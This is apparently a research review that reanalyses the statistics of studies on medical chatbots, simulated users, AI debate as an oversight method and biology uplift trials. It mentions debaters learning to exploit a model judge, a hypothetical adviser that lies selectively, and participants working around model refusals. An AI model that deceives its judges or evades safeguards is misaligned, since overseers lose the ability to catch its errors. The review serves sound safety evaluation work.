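The comparison group's lead in naming conditions is too large to be due to chance. The lead is at least 12 percentage points, and the standard error of a difference is about 4 points, assuming equal groups of about 325 people and counting each person once. The evidence on choosing an action is less precise. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one model's users and the comparison group only if that difference was at least about 11 points, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

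The models were also much better at naming conditions than at recommending what to do. Even if people using the models had done as well as the models did alone, more than four in ten of their decisions about what to do would have been wrong.

### Where the information got lost

People often left out relevant details, and they also misunderstood or ignored what the chatbot told them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message containing only part of the relevant information.

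The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations. So about 30 of the 60 percentage points were lost before the model gave its suggestions, and another 30 between those suggestions and the person's final answer. The second loss is easier to understand given that the models usually suggested more than one condition, most of their suggestions were wrong, and someone without medical training had little basis for choosing among them.

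The models were partly at fault. Two participants described symptoms of the bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A larger set of conversations on other subjects shows the first kind of loss in more detail. For Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, people consulted a chatbot about multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The researchers examined more than 300 conversations about questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that the person using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% a wrong one. In most cases the person had not copied out the question but had asked something related, often without a fact needed to solve it. (GPT-4o itself classified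 the conversations, so these percentages may contain some errors.)

### Imagined illness and older models

Nobody in the Oxford trial was ill. Participants worked from written scenarios, and it is unclear whether this made the task harder or easier. They couldn't report symptoms that the scenario omitted, and they may have read the chatbot's replies less carefully than someone in pain would. But the scenario listed the symptoms, while a real patient may not know which ones matter. Role-play affected all four groups, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

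Ten scenarios are also a small sample of medicine. All three models were old by the time the journal article appeared, and a newer model might be better at asking for missing symptoms. A trial of three older models cannot establish the conclusion in the University of Oxford's announcement (2026) that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician".

A more recent study had real patients but no comparison group. Ninety-eight people at a clinic in Boston talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety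 reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added information in up to six.

This is encouraging, but without a comparison group the study can't show whether the chatbot helped. Zero stops in 98 conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. These patients were also about to see a doctor, so they did not have to decide alone whether they needed one.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

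Bean and colleagues checked whether a test without human users would have predicted their result. They first gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. For some conditions, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded in the scenarios.

They then had a language model play the patient, using the same scenario and the same three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, against less than 35% for people using the chatbots. Someone who had run only the simulation would have concluded that chatbot users did better than the comparison group, which scored 47%, but the real users did worse.

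Chang and colleagues found that exam scores can also mislead people choosing between models. When the models worked alone and answered in their own words, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. When people used the two models, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Llama made more mistakes, but people sometimes noticed them.

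The gap between simulated and real patients resembles the problem with *Overcooked* agents that scored well with copies of themselves and poorly with people. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and can repeat it in complete, orderly sentences. It doesn't tire of questions or skim a long reply. An assistant that assumes the user has mentioned everything important will do well with a simulated patient, because the assumption is correct.

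Cross-play can expose habits that an *Overcooked* agent doesn't share with other agents. Using one company's language model to test another's is only a weak form of cross-play, because models from different companies have learned from similar text and have all been trained as helpful assistants.

### Simulated customers against real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators from many developers with 451 people. It used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles returns for a simulated customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. The people played the customer in the same 165 tasks as the simulators, with three conversations per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

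The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators, and the highest rate was 77.8%. That figure is partly luck because it is the maximum of 31 results, so the usual exaggeration is probably less than 14 points. But chance doesn't explain why most of these simulators erred in the same direction.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier than real people did. They tended to give more details at once, such as names and order numbers, and were less likely to get angry. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

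Making a simulator behave more like a person is hard. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions using what they had learned about real customers. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Four models specially trained to imitate users produced success rates below the human figure, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. Lower success rates therefore don't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic.

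Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it completed in all five. The average success rate in simulation was 50% by design.

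The agent's success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as in simulation, but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups remained significant after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. A simulator can therefore predict the average success rate accurately for one group and overestimate it by about 11 points for another.

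Large errors can also cancel out in an average. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with only 39% of US participants. On tasks that always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 31%. Part of the second difference is probably due to chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Each simulated success rate also has only three tasks, so the exact pattern might not recur with other tasks.

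Both studies used role-play, as the Oxford trial did, so they compare simulators with people who were pretending to be customers. Few recorded conversations are available for testing new simulators. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reuses 483 of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. A simulator that matches those participants still needs to be tested against other people.

### Studies in which simulation came closer

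*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that simulated users can be used to rank assistants. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models on mathematics problems or documents. A simulator with basic instructions produced ratings that correlated with people's at 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. When the researchers added a profile of each user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

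These correlations are probably somewhat inflated. The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was trying to match. If a poor tutor leaves a student asking for repeated clarification, the profile describes someone who often seeks clarification, which gives the simulator a hint about the tutor. In document writing, people rated all the models about the same except for two weak ones, so much of the agreement may come from the simulator identifying those two. Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants by simulation. In mathematics, GPT-5 scored 8.89 out of 10 and GPT-4.1 scored 8.87, a difference far too small to trust.

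Training on real conversations also helps. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on their participants' conversations and tested it on new questions. Across questions, the correlation between its accuracy and people's rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. Before training, the simulator predicted people's results less well than the AI's own accuracy did, mainly because it failed to reproduce human mistakes. The simulator learned from one population, as did the Hanabi proxies trained on game records, and the test did not include a new AI model.

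*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) reports similar outcomes with people and simulations. Its agent answers a question by messaging colleagues who each hold some of the information. In 100 cases, a person replaced one of the simulated colleagues. The agent averaged 50 points out of 100 with a person involved and 44 when all the colleagues were simulated. The margin of error on that difference could be as large as 14 points, so the study can't rule out a sizeable gap. The test was also an easy one, because the other colleagues were still simulated and the person had the relevant documents available.

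In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a cooking simulator in which an assistant watches and advises a simulated cook. To check their automatic measure of advice quality, they asked 45 people to cook with three assistants and rank them. The measure agreed with people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons. This is limited evidence because three assistants form only three pairs. The figure mainly shows that most people agreed with one ordering, and a random ordering of three has a one-in-six chance of matching the most popular one. The simulated cooks were similar to people in the length of their remarks and how often they asked for guidance, but talked to the assistant far more often.

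Simulated users and real people led to different conclusions in a writing task. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two methods for learning a user's style from the user's edits to article summaries. With simulated users, both methods needed only one edit to beat a system that learned nothing. With people, only one method brought a significant improvement, and the researchers distrust that result because the participants who used it mostly just deleted sentences. They conclude that simulations can show a rough trend but miss its strength and important details.

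The results from human participants in that study are too weak to show that the methods don't work. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 34 for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged, which left between 8 and 13 per group. There is clearer evidence that the simulated users behaved differently from people. When the summaries were for children, the simulated users' edited versions averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's.

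### What a simulated user can settle

On this evidence, a simulated user can distinguish a clearly bad assistant from a good one if someone has already compared the simulator with people on that kind of task. Using it to rank assistants of similar quality is riskier, because its error may differ between assistants. Suppose assistant A asks about missing symptoms and assistant B answers at once. With real people, A is right 60% of the time and B 50%. A simulated patient that volunteers every symptom makes A's questions unnecessary, so A might rise to 72% and B to 75%, which would overstate the accuracy of both and wrongly rank B first.

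Absolute success rates depend heavily on who plays the user. In the cooking simulator, one version of Google's Gemini Flash finished 33% of its tasks in time with help from a small model, and the next version finished 64% with help from the same model. In *Lost in Simulation*, changing only the simulated customer moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67% to 76%. Both studies kept the assistant the same, so its quality can't explain these differences.

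Simulations are least reliable for rare failures. A thousand simulated conversations without dangerous advice would put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for that simulated user. In the Oxford trial, a small change in the user's wording separated good advice from dangerous advice, and simulators vary their wording less than people do. Simulations can also point developers to the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people. Most failures with people began with the user, for example through a misunderstanding.

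Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is a sensible way to check a ranking, but it can't replace a large human study of safety, because a few hundred conversations with people will probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand.

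## Debate experiments: do AI arguments help people judge correctly?

People who consulted a medical chatbot often could not tell which of its suggestions was right. One proposed remedy is to have two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is correct. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI that knows more than its supervisors. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so a non-expert judge could find the truth.

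To test whether AI arguments help people judge correctly, researchers need judges who know less than the debaters. Many have used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters know the story, and the judge sees little or none of it. The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies compared debate with different alternatives. In several studies, people's judgments were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single adviser who was wrong half the time. There is much less evidence that debate works better than the alternatives people would have in practice.

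### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), 14 experienced writers each argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters and picked up to three short quotations from the story. Then 194 Mechanical Turk workers had 90 seconds to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and they could search the story during that time.

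On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Workers were also most accurate on the other questions when they had quotations but no arguments. The study was large enough to easily detect a five-point benefit from the arguments, since three workers judged each of roughly 1,500 questions in each condition.

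The writers had not responded to each other, so the same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The team tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the better half and allowed them five minutes per judgement. The judges, who could decline to answer, chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% after reading both rounds of arguments. The difference was not significant, but the reported degrees of freedom imply that the analysis covered only 13 judges, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

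### Debates between people

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed several features at once. Their judges never had access to the story and saw only what the debaters quoted, with software marking the quotations as genuine. Judges could question the debaters and ask for further rounds, at a small cost to their score. The comparison was a session with one adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer at random. (The papers call this consultancy.)

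The 19 participants served as both experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team and one was a master's student. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 single-adviser sessions (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with one adviser. The margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the result doesn't rule out a debate advantage as large as the 10 points found with human experts. GPT-4 was also worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it advised the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did.

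The main result is fragile. A simple calculation puts the advantage of human debate between 0 and 21 points. Two judges made 36 of the 154 debate judgements and got every one right. Without them, accuracy in debates would be about 79%. Dropping the best judges from only one condition would be unfair, but the difference shows how much two people can affect the results of a study this size. An analysis that allowed for differences between judges gave p = 0.0487, barely under the 0.05 threshold.

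That analysis did not account for differences between debaters, who also took part repeatedly. It also could not fully correct for timing, because debates began in February and the researchers did not introduce the single adviser until June. By then, some participants had changed and others had months of practice. Practice could bias the comparison either way, since it helps both judges and the people trying to deceive them.

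### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained a clearer result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a second copy picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 recruits as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of single-adviser sessions. They scored 60% without help, but on a different set of questions.

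The test's 953 judgements came from only 21 people, who each made about 45, and covered only 47 questions. Judges either questioned the AI or read a finished transcript, in both debate and single-adviser sessions, which made four conditions. Each question therefore got about five judgements per condition, and one badly chosen quotation could mislead all five judges. If judgements on the same question correlate at 0.3, the effective sample size in each condition falls from 235 to about 107, and the margin of error around 88% grows from about 4 points to 6. Repeated judgements by the same person could widen it further.

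The comparison between conditions is less affected, because the same judges and questions appear in both. For finished transcripts, debate's advantage had p = 0.001. Even if the test treated all judgements as independent, the variance would have to be nearly three times as large as assumed to make that result non-significant. For sessions with questions from the judge, p was 0.048, so almost any correction for dependence would make the result non-significant.

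Khan and colleagues had also run smaller experiments while developing the method. Judges were more accurate with debate than with the single adviser in every experiment that compared the two, and their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% when GPT-4 models debated. These experiments used new questions and varied the models and instructions, but they drew on the same pool of judges, so they are good evidence that the result holds for other stories but weaker evidence that it holds for other judges.

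### Judges with opinions of their own

Later studies used real-world questions instead of questions about a hidden story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people through Prolific, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after receiving arguments from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser.

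The 10-point difference in final accuracy comes from 448 sessions of each kind and would remain significant after a moderate correction for repeated judgements. Debate's lead was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 among sceptics, where it was not significant. But the difference between these two leads could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10 by a simple calculation), so the study does not establish that debate works less well for sceptics.

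In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided repeated judgements by giving each of their 507 participants only one session, on a little-known scientific or technical subject such as mirror-image molecules. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among people who read a debate and then answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among people with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

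The large apparent gain for debate may partly reflect the group's low starting score. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and if that was partly bad luck, it would have improved somewhat just by guessing again. The percentages imply that this group had 92 people and the single-adviser group had 80. With 92 people, 57.6% is not significantly better than chance. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, with a margin of error of 15 points.

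Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The final accuracy is clearly better than guessing, and the combined data give a more believable estimate of the gain. Debate's lead over the single adviser is then about 10 points, but still not statistically significant because so few people had the single adviser.

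### Which differences matter?

| Study | Judges | Access to the facts | Rounds | Compared with | Debate's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 crowd workers | 90 seconds with the story, plus quotations | 1 | quotations alone | about −2 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 selected freelancers | 5 minutes with the story, plus quotations | 2 | quotations alone | about −3, not significant |
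| Michael and colleagues | 19 students and researchers, with regular feedback | verified quotations only | 2.7 on average | one adviser, wrong half the time | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained and selected | verified quotations only | 3 | one adviser, wrong half the time | +10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 crowd workers, selected for their views | own knowledge and cited sources | 3 | one adviser, wrong half the time | +10 |
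| Carro and colleagues | 507 crowd workers, one session each | own knowledge | 3 | one adviser, wrong half the time | +9, not significant |

The results change from negative to positive when the comparison changes. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, while the later teams tested whether two opposing experts are better than one who may be lying. Both findings can be true, so the later studies are not failed replications of the earlier ones.

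Michael and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference. Their judges could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. The judges could also ask questions, and the debaters always had to expect another round. Researchers have tested only some of these features separately with people. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not judges could ask questions during a debate. In the two-round study by Parrish and colleagues, adding counter-arguments made no significant difference, but the judges could still consult the story.

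None of these studies randomly assigned people to judge with or without training, or with or without access to the story. Trained judges were correct 84% and 88% of the time after debates, compared with 70% and 58% for the crowd workers in the two most recent studies. But the crowd workers had different questions and no hidden story with verified quotations, so it is unclear how much of the gap, if any, is due to training. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, by about the same amount for both groups. This suggests that debate's advantage does not depend on training, though the margins of error are wide enough to allow a sizeable difference between the groups.

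It is also unclear how much arguments help once a judge has good quotations. Khan and colleagues tested this with a language model as judge, and it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. The same was true of the crowd workers in 2022. None of these studies repeated that test with human judges who could not see the story. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

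Another possibility is that judges benefit from hearing both sides, even if the sides don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this with a language-model judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two advisers who argued independently for opposite answers, and 65.7% with a debate. Hearing a second side therefore accounted for more than half of debate's advantage over a single adviser on hard questions, and nearly all of it on easy ones.

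### How reliable must a single adviser be?

Michael and colleagues chose a harsh comparison, an adviser who is wrong half the time. It was meant to represent the worst case, an AI that has learned to sound truthful without being truthful. But as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, people who use AI today often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, and that model may be right far more than half the time.

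The data from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Judges ended up with the right answer in about 84% of sessions where the adviser argued for it, and in about 37% of sessions where the adviser argued against it. If the adviser is right with probability p, the expected accuracy is

p × 84% + (1 − p) × 37%.

When p is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70% that people achieved with debate. The threshold would probably be lower in practice, because people who knew that the adviser was usually right would follow it more often. The same calculation for the human experts in the study by Michael and colleagues gives a threshold of about 0.86.

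A fairer test would let the adviser choose which answer to argue for. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on human oversight of AI, used such an adviser as the baseline in two studies with people and found no overall advantage for the forms of assistance it tested. Its authors knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any such method had outperformed a modern model free to choose its answer. The study by Carro and colleagues does not fill this gap, since they also assigned the adviser its answer.

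For safety, though, rare but serious errors can matter more than average accuracy, as a referee of the 2024 meta-analysis pointed out. An adviser that lied only where a lie does serious damage could still give judges higher average accuracy than debate, but judges like Rahman's would find the truth in only 37% of the cases where it lied. Debate might do much better in those cases, and the experiments with an unreliable adviser are the relevant evidence on this.

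### From reading questions to supervising stronger AI

The experiments with hidden stories show that people can identify the right answer without the information the debaters have, but a more capable AI would also have an advantage in reasoning and persuasion. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct. A judge of a scientific plan or a large computer program may have no equivalent way to check the debaters' claims. The researchers also selected questions with one clearly correct answer and gave judges only two options, whereas in real use, all of an AI system's proposals may be wrong.

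The debaters' weaknesses may also have made the task easier. Developers had trained all the AI debaters to be helpful and honest, and none had learned to deceive these judges through long practice. In the human debates, 46% of the judges' mistakes involved an honest debater who failed to use important evidence, so better debaters could raise accuracy. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and these experiments cannot show which side would gain more.

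At 88% accuracy, judges still get about one decision in eight wrong. Khan and colleagues found that combining six judges' answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Combining answers helps when judges make different mistakes, but would not help against an argument that fools nearly everyone.

Training an AI system through debate would require far more judgements than people can supply, so language models would have to make most of them. With Khan's debaters, language-model judges were at best 76% accurate with debate and 54% with one adviser. People were also more accurate with debate, but the gap was about half as large. The language models also preferred longer arguments and were overconfident, whereas human judges of debates were underconfident. People had very similar accuracy with two sets of weaker debaters that language models rated far apart.

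Newer models do not reliably behave like human judges either. Rahman and colleagues found that models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for real people. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not significantly. These models already knew many of the answers, so they were poor substitutes for a judge who has to learn from the debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

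Using a model as judge adds another risk, because debaters can learn its weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. People would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions throughout training, including decisions in debates on new subjects.

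To isolate the value of debate, an experiment would give human judges the same questions under four conditions: quotations alone, one adviser free to choose its answer, two advisers who do not respond to each other, and a full debate. It would need about 900 independent judgements per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. That is nearly as many as Khan and colleagues collected across all four of their conditions.

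## Biology trials: does AI help novices with dangerous work?

In biology uplift trials, researchers test whether AI makes people better at work related to biological weapons, or at a harmless stand-in for it. A higher score is therefore a sign of danger, unlike in most of the experiments described so far. Developers have cited the results when deciding which safeguards a model needs. The trials show that the AI models of 2025 helped novices answer hard biology questions on a computer. The only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit, but its margin of error runs from a serious handicap to more than double the success rate.

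### Two early studies without significant uplift

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a planning exercise at RAND, a US research institute. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that 15 teams of three people took part. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, each team had up to 80 hours to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. On a nine-point scale, plans written with AI scored an average of 0.22 points lower than those written without it.

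Each team wrote one plan, so the 45 people provided only 15 observations. If each of the three conditions had five teams, two conditions would have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant. The exercise could easily have missed a large benefit.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant was given five written tasks, and graders scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students.

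OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depends on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If it corrected for all 50 comparisons, each needed a p-value below 0.1%. With 25 people per condition, that threshold cuts the chance of detecting a medium effect from about one in two to less than one in ten. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would be significant without the correction.

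The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was wrong because the study had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that a non-significant result cannot prove that AI has no effect. He is right on both points, but an uncorrected test of total accuracy would have been fully convincing only if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure in advance.

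Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The experts with GPT-4 were ahead on all five tasks, which he compares to five coins coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably lead on every task. He also notes that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would give the GPT-4 group a lead at least that large about one time in six.

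The larger gain among experts is also hard to interpret. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The difference could be due to expertise, the unrestricted model, or chance.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A person can write a good plan without a steady hand or experience with laboratory equipment. To test practical work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. Of the participants, 77, chosen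 at random, could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

The researchers registered in advance that the main outcome would be completion of the three central tasks. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

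The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79. With so few successes, its margin of error is very large. A standard method calculates the margin on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65.

The 95% interval is then 0.79 × e^(±1.96 × 0.65), or about 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62. By either calculation, access to AI may have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

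The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. On one task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025). These p-values count only differences in AI's favour, and the researchers tested several tasks. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this evidence is weakened by overlap between the comparisons, since people who reach a late step have usually completed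 the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They present the upper end of the interval as a probable ceiling on the effect. This is the trial's most informative estimate, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Five tasks are also very few for estimating how much the benefit varies between tasks.

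### Ruling out a dangerous uplift

A finding of "no significant uplift" is not evidence of safety, because an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that AI makes no difference, and a poor study is unlikely to provide enough evidence to reject it. If a company gave three people a chatbot and three others a search engine, and nobody completed the task, it could truthfully report no significant uplift.

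Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, researchers set the largest uplift they will tolerate. Afterwards, they conclude that the uplift is tolerable only if the upper limit of its confidence interval is below that threshold. A small trial usually fails this test because its interval is wide and the upper limit is therefore high.

For a safety decision, only the upper end of the interval matters, although a full equivalence test checks both ends. With a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the uplift tolerable, the Active Site counts give an upper limit of about 2.3 for the ratio of success rates. The trial therefore rules out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. However, Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit and set neither a doubling nor a tripling as the limit in advance. Anyone who chose a tripling now would be picking a limit that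 the data are already known to pass.

If AI made no difference and about 6% of people succeeded, a trial would need roughly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out that AI doubles the success rate. If 18.8% succeeded, as the researchers had expected, about 110 per group would be enough. A longer trial or easier tasks could therefore help as much as more participants, by raising the success rate.

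Statistics cannot determine how much uplift is tolerable. The choice between a ratio and a difference also matters. From the same counts, the difference in success rates lies between about −9 and +6 percentage points. Doubling a success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one success per 1,000 attempts, while doubling it from 20% to 40% adds 200.

### Large gains on a computer

A study by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a much clearer benefit with models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

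That figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. For the eighth, the researchers gave all participants a key scientific paper, which may have left less for the AI to add.

The gain is too large and consistent to dismiss, but its margin of error is probably too narrow to apply to novices in general. Ten people without a science background gave all the answers to six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, not at random. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds and typically did one programming task each. Most of the ten were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues argue that this gave them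 little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they worked without AI.

The language models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25% and the best model alone scored 49%. In the terms of the 2024 meta-analysis, AI produced augmentation (novices did better with AI than without it) but usually not synergy (novices with AI did better than either novices or AI alone).

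Zhang, Knight and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The evidence for this is thin, because they did not compare models with and without safeguards, and people may not mention every refusal. The study also had at most 57 people, and no number of people out of 57 or fewer gives the 83.1% it reports for those who tried to verify the AI's answers. Both percentages fit a total of 77, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.

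### How trial results enter release decisions

Few companies publish trials of this kind. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. (It did not count OpenAI's study of GPT-4.)

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and risks, describes the company's trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only the internet averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%, and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

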